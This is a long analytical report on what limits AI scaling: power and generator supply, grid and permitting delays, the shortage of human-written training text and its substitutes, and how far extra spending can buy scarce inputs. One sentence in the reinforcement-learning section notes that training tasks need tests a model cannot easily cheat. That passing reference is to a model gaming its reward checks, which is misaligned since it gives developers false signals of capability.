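In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Epoch AI researchers Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main economic reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power.

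Patel's figures show how little. Owning and running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years. He estimates that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50, so electricity accounts for about ten cents, or 7 percent. He would also accept generators at $3,500 per kilowatt, against $1,500 for a combined-cycle plant. At 1.1 kilowatts per chip and 43,800 hours in five years, the extra cost is

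($3,500 − $1,500) × 1.1 / 43,800 ≈ $0.05 an hour

Even both increases together would make the chip only about 11 percent more expensive to run.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost far more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a complete off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, and Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI cloud capacity earns $10–12 billion a year. If the chips would otherwise sit idle, the plant pays for itself in five or six months.

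A developer that can postpone buying the chips loses only profit during a delay. Renting out an H100 for $2 an hour at a cost of $1.40 leaves a 30 percent margin, or $3.0–3.6 billion a year for each gigawatt. The plant then pays for itself if it avoids a delay of 17 to 20 months, and many grid delays are still longer than that. This assumes the generators are worthless once the grid connection arrives, although the owner could keep them as backup or sell them.

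Holbrook and colleagues claim a payback of only 20 days, based on revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt from selling access to a model. Their calculation attributes the model's entire value to the power plant, and it applies only to chips that serve paying customers, since chips used for training earn nothing directly.

Willingness to pay does not guarantee that generators will be available, however, so Patel's case depends on supply. AI companies would also pay several times the current price for an EUV tool, but ASML still cannot build many more of them. Patel's argument about supply is a good one. ASML is the only maker of EUV tools, but he counted 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment in early 2026, and he considers their supply chains much simpler than those for chips.

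Data centres could also use less power when demand is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at those times, the equivalent of a full shutdown for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky notes that they would already be doing this if it were easy.

Others expect power to remain a serious obstacle. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes a severe near-term supply crunch. Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won’t fix the problem* covers a report that finds on-site gas will probably be too small to prevent a large shortfall.

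Forecasts by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues support part of this view. The researchers expect the US grid to gain barely 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, for all its customers, and to have no spare capacity by 2027. On-site power would then have to supply most of the growth. A shortage of grid power would still raise costs and delay some sites, but it would limit AI's overall growth only if on-site generators became scarce too.

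### Turbines sold out to 2031

Buyers of large gas turbines already face long waits. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GE Vernova, one of the three main manufacturers, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. The company has promised to raise production to 24 gigawatts a year. At that rate, the backlog would take almost five years to clear, which fits the 2031 delivery date.

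The manufacturers remember how earlier booms ended. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, and then its orders fell sharply. From 2017 to 2022, both GE and Siemens had years when they made less than 10 gigawatts. GE Vernova's target of 24 gigawatts only returns it to roughly its 2007–2016 level, and the company does not plan to enlarge its factories. Siemens Energy plans to go from about 20 to over 30 gigawatts a year by 2028–30.

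Turbine blades are another obstacle. Four Western companies make most of them, from alloys that withstand extreme heat, and also supply jet engine makers. These suppliers are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if they expanded and demand then collapsed.

Utilities buy these large turbines too. If an AI company outbids a utility for a delivery slot, its data centre gets power sooner but the grid gets its new plant later, which pushes more developers towards on-site power. In that case, the purchase moves the shortage from one group of customers to another.

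Some of the backlog is speculative. Holbrook and colleagues describe buyers who paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them and now resell the delivery slots. Speculating on turbines costs more than speculating on a place in a grid queue, so the turbine backlog is probably less inflated. GE Vernova's new orders have been strong but have slowed, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*. The slowdown could mean that demand is cooling, or only that fewer buyers want a turbine that arrives in 2031.

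### Whether smaller generators solve the problem

Reciprocating engines relieve the turbine shortage because they come from a largely separate industry. They run at lower temperatures than turbines and consist mostly of cast iron, steel and aluminium. Manufacturers can also adapt engines already designed for ships and diesel backup generators. SemiAnalysis counted 12 suppliers with large data-centre orders for on-site generation in late 2025 and 22 by September 2026. The engine maker INNIO plans to expand from 3.5 gigawatts a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level.

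Ordinary substitution should look like this. The new suppliers add capacity, and few utilities compete for their engines. But orders are growing faster than that capacity. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site AI power, about 20 of them from the second quarter of 2026. The total is 25 times the 3 gigawatts they expect to be in use at the end of the year. At that rate of ordering, the engine makers could soon have long backlogs of their own.

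Every kind of generator also needs transformers, which change the voltage, and switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. Data centres use much of the same equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the transformers that connect generators to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. Kennedy gives four to five years for transformers, up from 24 to 30 months. The figures may cover different types, but in both the wait has at least roughly doubled. An off-grid site can avoid some of the largest transformers but still needs a lot of medium-voltage equipment.

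Electricians are harder to replace. According to Dwarkesh Patel, building the 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take over 400,000 people, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel, whom he interviewed, called labour a "humongous constraint" and expected electricians' wages to double or triple. SemiAnalysis forecasts a shortage of 288,000 workers in 2027, with electricians accounting for about 30 percent of the hours on site.

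The choice of generator affects which workers a site needs. A combined-cycle plant needs boilermakers, of whom the country has only 10,200. An engine plant needs no boilermakers but more electricians, so it competes for them with the data centre next door.

Factories could do much of this work instead. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that assembling the mechanical and electrical systems in a factory cuts on-site labour by 63 percent and licensed electricians' hours by 85 percent. If the Abilene figure fell by 63 percent, 100 gigawatts would need about 155,000 workers on site. Training that many people and building the factories takes years rather than decades.

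### Air permits and local opposition

Gas plants emit nitrogen oxides, which can aggravate lung disease. A US plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year, if it ran constantly, normally needs a full federal review, which can add years. A plant that emits 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour reaches that threshold at about 259 megawatts. In Dallas and Houston, where the air is already polluted, the threshold is 25 tons, which the same kind of plant reaches at 26 megawatts.

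States differ in how they apply these rules, and developers choose locations accordingly. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its Colossus 2 data centre in March 2025. By late August, SemiAnalysis had counted enough cooling equipment there for about 200 megawatts. xAI put the power plant just across the border in Mississippi, which classed the turbines as temporary and let them run for up to a year without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

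Their concern has some basis. Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines there.

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, ran into much more trouble than Shackelford. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two separate gas plants, each designed to stay just under the 250-ton threshold. One could have emitted 521 tons at full output, so the developer promised to limit its use and keep emissions to 248.9 tons. State officials considered that too close to the limit to enforce, and the developer lowered the cap to 245 tons. The public sent about 7,155 comments.

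In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But the state's supreme court still halted the permit process in August and refused in September to let it resume.

Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in demand, so the switch to them also created a need for supercapacitors, which store and release power very quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter's 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells would need about 1.6 gigawatts of supercapacitors. The largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 megawatts.

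The gas supply is late as well. A pipeline to the site was due in August 2026, but it had no approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in the spring of 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Fuel cells can face local resistance elsewhere too. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for a 73-megawatt installation at an Amazon data centre.

### Training across several sites

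The largest training runs pose a separate problem because they need so much power in one place. In 2025 they drew about 100–150 megawatts each. EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that each will draw 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. The largest power plant in the United States has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts.

The forecast combines three trends. Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI expects computing hardware to become 33 to 52 percent more efficient each year, and training runs to last 10 to 20 percent longer, which spreads the same energy over more days. Dividing the first figure by the other two gives the growth in power:

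4.2 / (1.52 × 1.20) ≈ 2.3 and 4.2 / (1.33 × 1.10) ≈ 2.9

Power per run would therefore grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, up from about 2.2-fold. Reaching 4 gigawatts in 2030 would take only about twofold growth a year, so the low end of the forecast allows for slower growth in training compute.

A developer can split one training run among several data centres, which reduces the power needed at each site but requires more network capacity between them. In the simplest version, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their changes.

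The amount of data to send depends on the size of the model. If the model has a trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit a second. That delay is tolerable if the sites exchange changes every few minutes, and compression or less frequent exchanges could reduce it.

Developers have already synchronised training between sites 15 to 50 miles apart. In October 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. Each would need a little over 800 megawatts on average, less than the campus in Shackelford County.

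Splitting a run this way lets developers use spare grid capacity in many places, but the twelve sites would still need 10 gigawatts of generation in total, along with the transformers and electricians to connect it. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they spread training over long distances. Single sites have so far kept up with the growth of training runs. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than power per training run had grown in the past.

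## Human text and the substitutes for it

Most training data has been text written by people, whose supply is closer to fixed than that of any other input. The "data wall" is the point at which training would need more human-written text than exists.

Developers count text in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data* (2022) was the first widely cited forecast of when text would run out. It gave dates of around 2024 for high-quality text and between about 2032 and 2040 for low-quality text. The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) replaced those dates with a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. "Running out" here means that a single training run would use the whole stock.

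### Counting the web's text

Villalobos and colleagues start from Google's search index, which they estimate at 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each of these numbers is uncertain, especially the first. A simulation that allows for this gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

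Filtering experiments suggest that only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough for training, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which raises the estimate by a factor of three to five. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* puts the adjusted total at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

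The 300 trillion therefore already counts each useful page several times. *A Stargate for Data* (Will Depue, 2026) gives the same number as the amount of useful public text, without mentioning repetition. Adding the benefit of repetition to that number would count the benefit twice.

Stricter definitions give much smaller stocks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text and describes training sets as approaching that limit. But two models from 2025 had already trained on more than that, Alibaba's Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, according to Nesov (2025) in *Slowdown After 2028*. The 10 trillion estimate must therefore refer to a small top tier of text.

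Those two datasets fit the 2.4-fold annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues projected. Meta's Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the largest published datasets grew 2.4- to 2.7-fold in about a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) measured long-run growth of 2.7-fold a year and concluded that training runs could exhaust public text before 2027. A rough check with the reserve formula gives a slightly later date. If use starts at 40 trillion tokens in early 2025 and grows 2.7-fold a year, while a stock of 300 trillion grows 3 percent a year, use catches up with the stock after 2.1 years. The trend is based mostly on open models, though, because OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of their largest training sets.

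Some people in the industry have placed the wall in the past. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI had already exhausted all human data, and a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world had reached "peak data". Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with published datasets smaller than most estimates of the stock. More recent accounts are milder. Depue wrote in July 2026 that developers were "entering a data-limited regime". Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), published in September, judged that scarce text was already reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs "somewhat". (Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text.)

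The shortage is also worse in some languages than in others. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. If that share applied to the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, less than 7 trillion would be Chinese, before any filtering.

### Why more compute calls for more text

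Pre-training a model with N parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. The model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. A 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla found that loss follows this pattern:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. A developer who enlarges only the model shrinks the second term and leaves the third where it was. Since α and β are about equal, the cheapest way to lower the loss is to increase parameters and tokens in the same proportion. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula for compute gives

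D = √(20C/6)

OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, took an estimated 2 to 5 × 10^25 operations. For the upper figure, the formula gives about 13 trillion tokens. A run a thousand times larger, at 5 × 10^28 operations, would need about 410 trillion tokens, or 32 times as many. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so the text needed for efficient training doubles every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year.

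Datasets have grown even faster than this because developers often train a small model on more text than the formula recommends, which costs more in training but makes the model cheaper to run. At five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, the same training compute uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this practice would exhaust the supply of human text a year sooner.

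### Sparse models need still more

Many recent models are sparse. They contain many separate groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A sparse model can therefore have many more parameters than a conventional, "dense" model without needing more computation per token.

Vladimir Nesov argues that this saving uses up text faster. He relies on a January 2025 study of how much text sparse models need for efficient training. A model that uses one-eighth of its parameters at a time needed about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and one that uses a thirty-second needed about six times as many. Nesov also starts from a higher dense ratio, because Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter to be best for Llama 3. His ratios for sparse models are therefore 120 and 240. Putting them in place of the 20 in the formula gives these requirements:

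| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Text for 4 × 10^27 operations | Text for 5 × 10^28 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3 ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| One-eighth active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One thirty-second active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Nesov thought the first size would be possible in 2026 and the second in 2028 or 2029, if developers could still finance it. The sparsest model would need about 3.5 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio implies. With requirements doubling every year, it would reach any given limit 1.8 years sooner. Sparsity accounts for about 1.3 years of that, and the higher starting ratio accounts for the other half-year.

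The argument is right about the direction of the effect, but the size is less certain because the estimate combines two separate measurements and extends both to models far larger than those in the experiments. The ratios also assume that the supply of fresh text is unlimited. A developer who runs short can make the model less sparse, or train a larger one on fewer tokens, and accept a somewhat higher loss for the same compute. Sparse models would then lose part of their efficiency advantage, and their developers would need more chips to reach the same result.

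### Reading the same text again

The simplest substitute for new text is to train on existing text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

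They fitted the results with a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* was estimated at about 15. For U = 100 trillion and four passes, R is 3 and D′ is 372 trillion, so the 400 trillion tokens the developer processes are as useful as 372 trillion fresh ones.

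| Passes over the text | Equivalent in fresh text | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original | 91% |
| 8 | 6.6 times | 80% |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 63% |
| Unlimited | 16 times | approaches zero |

The later rows are too optimistic. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each repeated run with runs on fresh text and found that repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four to ten passes. The older formula puts that point at about 25 passes. It also implies that repetition can never do harm, but about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

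They put the half-value point at 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D includes repeats. That is about 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at Nesov's 240. Loss also stopped improving near that point when the amount of distinct text was fixed. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, four to ten passes make the text worth 2.5 to 5.5 times a single reading, close to the factor of three to five that Villalobos and colleagues had built into their estimate of the stock.

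Larger models tolerated less repetition of a fixed text. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. In Chai and Xiong's results, the damage from repetition depends on the amount of distinct text per parameter, and the 2-billion-parameter model had half a distinct token per parameter. A dense model trained with 5 × 10^28 operations would have about 20 trillion parameters, so 100 trillion distinct tokens would give it five per parameter. Four passes should then be reasonably safe, if the pattern holds at that scale.

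Repeating text may even be better than adding new, low-quality text. In one experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, two passes over the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia beat one pass over all of it. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay suspected that huge datasets already contain the same ideas many times over, since the tenth explanation of an equation adds little to the first nine. If so, further passes over 40 trillion tokens may help less than experiments on smaller datasets suggest.

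### More compute on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained their models on only 200 million tokens. With standard methods, extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the models worse, because they memorised the text instead of learning general patterns.

Two changes helped. One was raising weight decay, which pushes parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual level. The other was training several models independently and averaging their predictions (an ensemble). In the table, "data efficiency" means how many times as much text the standard method would need to do equally well.

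| Method | Lowest loss with 200 million tokens | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Ensemble, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and a data efficiency of 3.75. If each model trained on the text 16 times, as their tuning rule implies, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations. That is about 11,000 times the compute needed to train a model of the Chinchilla-recommended size once through the same text. With unlimited text, a developer using that much compute would train on about a hundred times as many tokens.

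Compute and text therefore behave like complements once text is scarce enough. Better methods can raise the limit on what a given amount of text yields, and Kim and colleagues raised it fivefold. Their fitted curves predict the same gain for larger datasets, but their largest test used only 1.6 billion tokens, and Llama 4 Scout was trained on 25,000 times as many.

In one of their results, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a single model trained on 73 billion. This is less dramatic than it looks, because the single model used another team's standard settings, and better settings alone had already closed more than half of the gap between the two amounts of text.

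Diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing parts of a text instead of always predicting the next token, might also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that they get more out of repeated data than next-token models do. They too need extra compute to do so.

### Other human sources

Developers could also look beyond public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the images on the web are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and the video to 1,350 trillion. The total is about three times the indexed web's text, but a language model learns much less from a token of video than from a token of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a single frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Epoch AI is more optimistic in its 2025 report, which says such data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more, provided that training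 on it improves the abilities developers care about.

Computer code is a closer substitute. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing it into the training data could double the effective amount of text, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

Social media platforms and messaging apps hold perhaps 2,000 trillion tokens of text that search engines cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues say that using all of it would delay the point at which developers run out of human text by about a year and a half. They consider this unlikely because it would seriously violate users' privacy, much of the text is low quality, and rival companies control different parts of it. Books and company records are smaller but better sources. Depue says that Anthropic has scanned books, and he expects developers to buy more private datasets.

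Paying people to write is another option. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost that Villalobos and colleagues put at hundreds of billions of dollars. That cost no longer seems absurd compared with AI capex of nearly $1 trillion a year, but the typing speed is unrealistic because it leaves writers no time to think about what they write.

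### Text written by models

Models can produce almost any quantity of text. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) cites a company figure that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026. That monthly total is more than ten times the estimated stock of usable human text, although it probably includes text that users supplied.

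A model trained only on another model's output can lose whatever was rare in the original human text. Suppose a fact appears in one document in a million, and a developer generates a million documents from a model that has learned this frequency exactly. The chance that none of them contains the fact is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. In that case, a new model trained only on those documents could not learn the fact. Over several generations of models, more and more rare material disappears and the output becomes uniform, which researchers call model collapse. Keeping the human text in the training mix prevents this loss, because the fact is still in the original document.

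Kim and colleagues tested such a mixture. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate text without a prompt, and trained a new model of the same size on both the real and the generated text. The new model clearly outperformed the first and matched the loss of 3.43 that they had estimated for a single model of unlimited size. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, the new model had a lower loss, 3.36.

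The machine-written text in this experiment added no new facts about the world. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on another model's output works like averaging the two models, so the gain comes from using the same human text more fully. The experiment covered only one generation of small models, but it shows that training on machine-written text need not lower quality when developers keep the original text.

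Quality is more likely to suffer when generated text replaces human text, when the process is repeated over several model generations, or when nobody checks the output for errors. Forethought notes that purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mix of synthetic and human text. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* describes how models pick up false statements from the output of earlier models.

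Checking generated text helps most where a computer can do it, as in mathematics and programming. But it increases the compute needed for each useful token. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, and generating one takes about two. If one attempt in ten passes the check and the developer trains only on those that pass, each useful token takes 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, more than four times as many as a token of human text.

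### Tasks in place of text

Reinforcement learning further reduces the need for human text. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as writing software that must pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to high scores more likely. Because the model learns from its own attempts, the developer needs problems instead of worked answers.

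This requires much less human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and generated trillions of tokens from them, on the order of 100,000 for each human one. The computation is used to generate the attempts, run the software in which the model acts and, for some tasks, run a second model as a judge.

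Someone still has to build the tasks, and each needs a problem at the right level of difficulty, a simulated workplace and a test that the model cannot easily cheat. Forethought describes companies that turn existing software into tasks by asking a model to rebuild it, and reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Depue thinks hard tasks are "quickly" running out as well, because the first ones also came from the web.

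Developers pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, by Depue's count. He expects this to exceed $100 billion by 2030, which would require spending to almost double every year. Revenue at one supplier, Snorkel AI, grew 18-fold within a year, according to *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), a report in China's Science and Technology Daily. Still, $7 billion is less than 1 percent of AI capex. If data were already as tight a constraint as Depue believes, developers would probably spend more on it, unless good tasks are hard to find at any price.

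Nesov doubted in 2025 that reinforcement learning could take over from pre-training. He cited experiments in which a model trained with reinforcement learning beat its original version when each had a few attempts at a problem, but lost when each had many. The crossover came somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. These results suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. He saw no public evidence that the gains reached far beyond competition mathematics and programming.

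That doubt has weakened. Forethought credits new techniques such as reinforcement learning with sustaining the pace of progress in 2025 despite the shortage of good text. Depue attributes much of the visible progress in 2026 to specially collected data and tasks. That year an AI model also settled the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry rather than a competition exercise. A reader of Depue's essay cautioned that mathematics has a large written literature to build on, while data on what happens inside living cells are sparse.

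Forethought finds that what models learn from these tasks transfers only to a limited extent, so developers may have to build tasks for most parts of each job they want to automate. Much of the knowledge these jobs require was never written down, so more compute can't recover it from web text. Someone has to record people at work or run experiments to get it.

### How far the wall has moved

If the text needed for efficient training doubles every year, each doubling of the effective supply delays the shortage by a year. The gains in this table come from the experiments and estimates above.

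| Source of extra training data | Gain in effective supply | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same text | 2.5 to 5.5 times | 1.3–2.5 years |
| Weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 times, in small experiments | 1.9 years |
| Adding code | up to 2 times | up to 1 year |
| Adding images and video | about 4 times, if they taught as much as text | 2 years |
| Adding private text | up to 3 times | about 1.5 years |

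Adding up the last column would be wrong, because the 2028 forecast already includes repetition and nobody has tested the other methods together at a large scale. Even a generous combination only postpones the date, because the need for text keeps doubling while human writing hardly grows.

Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning is not limited by the size of the web. Epoch AI expects synthetic or multimodal data to be enough for training to keep growing until 2030, and that seems likely. The shortage of new human text still matters for pre-training, where developers will get less from each additional chip than they did when fresh text was plentiful.

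The shortage of text has thus mostly turned into demand for compute, and to a smaller extent for expert labour. This fits one part of the hidden-depletion account, since the substitutes for the shrinking supply of text use chips and power, which are also scarce. How much extra compute they need is uncertain. Epoch AI cites reports that post-training could soon use as much compute as pre-training. That would double the compute for each model, equal to about six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

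## What more spending can and cannot buy

Most substitutes for a scarce input, from on-site power plants to repeated training on the same text, cost extra money, so money can ease almost any other shortage to some degree. But AI companies now get much of their money from outside investors, who can stop investing much faster than a chip maker can build a factory.

### Buying memory when nobody has any to spare

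A company short of an input can try to outbid other users. SK Hynix's chairman, Chey Tae-won, says in now財經's *AI丨SK海力士:擬允許客戶租用記憶晶片* that heavy buying by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, has sharply raised the price of memory for phones, consumer electronics and electric cars. Apple cited memory costs when it raised the prices of Macs and iPads. When customers put off buying these devices because of the higher prices, a little more memory is left for data centres.

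Companies can also pay to build much sooner by using sites that already have permits and a large power connection instead of empty land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Fluidstack, Anthropic's data-centre partner, agreed to rent from five such projects so that several developers could build in parallel. Anthropic gets its data-centre capacity earlier, but the deals add no capacity to the grid.

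Some buyers have offered to pay for a supplier's expansion. The Korea Times' *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026) cites six people who said customers had proposed investing in production lines reserved for those customers. Three said customers had offered to finance equipment such as EUV tools. But SK Hynix already had plenty of cash and worried that such deals would tie it to particular buyers at lower prices. One person said available capacity was "essentially zero right now", whatever a customer offered.

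Long-term contracts may help more than the cash itself. Memory makers hesitate to build for demand that might disappear. Some contracts under discussion would have customers pay 30 to 40 percent in advance, which would move part of that risk to the buyer and should make a supplier more willing to build. Chey has also suggested leasing memory chips instead of selling them, which would spread out customers' payments but not produce any more chips.

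Chipmakers are expanding, but slowly compared with demand. SK Hynix has brought forward the schedule for its Yongin factory complex by 12 years and still does not expect to meet demand from AI, according to *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026). SK Hynix and Samsung plan to spend about $530 billion on new factories as part of a South Korean programme to double capacity within five years, which is growth of only about 15 percent a year.

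### How much a doubled budget buys

How far extra spending raises supply depends on the elasticity of supply, *e*: the percentage by which the quantity rises when the price rises by 1 percent. Suppose the quantity supplied is Q = kP^e, where P is the price and k reflects existing factories and technology. Total spending is S = PQ. Substituting for the price gives

Q = k^(1/(1 + e)) · S^(e/(1 + e))

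so quantity grows as spending to the power e/(1 + e), and price grows as spending to the power 1/(1 + e).

| Elasticity of supply | Extra quantity from doubled spending | Rise in price | Share of the extra money that becomes supplier profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 25% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 67% |
| 0 | none | 100% | 100% |

The rest of the extra money covers the cost of producing the additional units. The elasticity is usually low at first and rises over the years as new factories open. In 2026 it was probably close to zero for HBM, because every supplier had sold out.

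A single developer can do much better than the table suggests, because it can take chips from its rivals. The AI industry as a whole can take them only from other users, and that gets harder as its share grows. Suppose total output is fixed and other users buy d percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. If AI's share of output is s, the elasticity that AI companies face is

e = d(1 − s)/s

At d = 0.5, doubling AI's spending has these effects:

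| AI's share beforehand | Elasticity at the start | Extra quantity for AI | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 70% | 18% |
| 60% | 0.33 | 16% | 73% |
| 86% | 0.08 | 5% | 91% |

The last two shares are close to SemiAnalysis's forecasts for AI's share of N3 wafers in 2026 and 2027. The value of d is only a guess, but with a higher one, outbidding phone makers would still work well while AI is a small customer and hardly at all once it is the main one.

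Past growth in compute owed a lot to better technology and earlier investment, both of which raise k. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If k had stayed the same, tripling the quantity supplied would have taken 4.3 times the spending at an elasticity of 3, and 27 times at 0.5. But the four leading US chip designers spent only 2.6 times as much in 2025 as in 2024 on HBM, one of the scarcest components. This comparison is rough, because HBM is only one component and the stock of compute is not the same as annual purchases.

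Higher prices have started to use up part of the budget. In spring 2026, Microsoft told investors that it expected capex of $190 billion that year, including $25 billion due to higher component prices. About 13 percent of the planned spending would therefore buy no additional equipment. Epoch AI forecasts nearly $1 trillion of AI capex across the industry in 2026, which would buy about 20 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt.

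### From company profits to borrowed money

Hyperscalers can pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in after running costs. What remains after capital expenditure (capex) is free cash flow. When capex exceeds operating cash flow, free cash flow turns negative, and the company has to borrow, sell shares or spend its savings.

Outside money now funds a large part of AI spending. According to Newswav, the Bank of England in late 2025 cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years. Large technology companies were expected to raise about half of their share from outside sources, mostly as debt.

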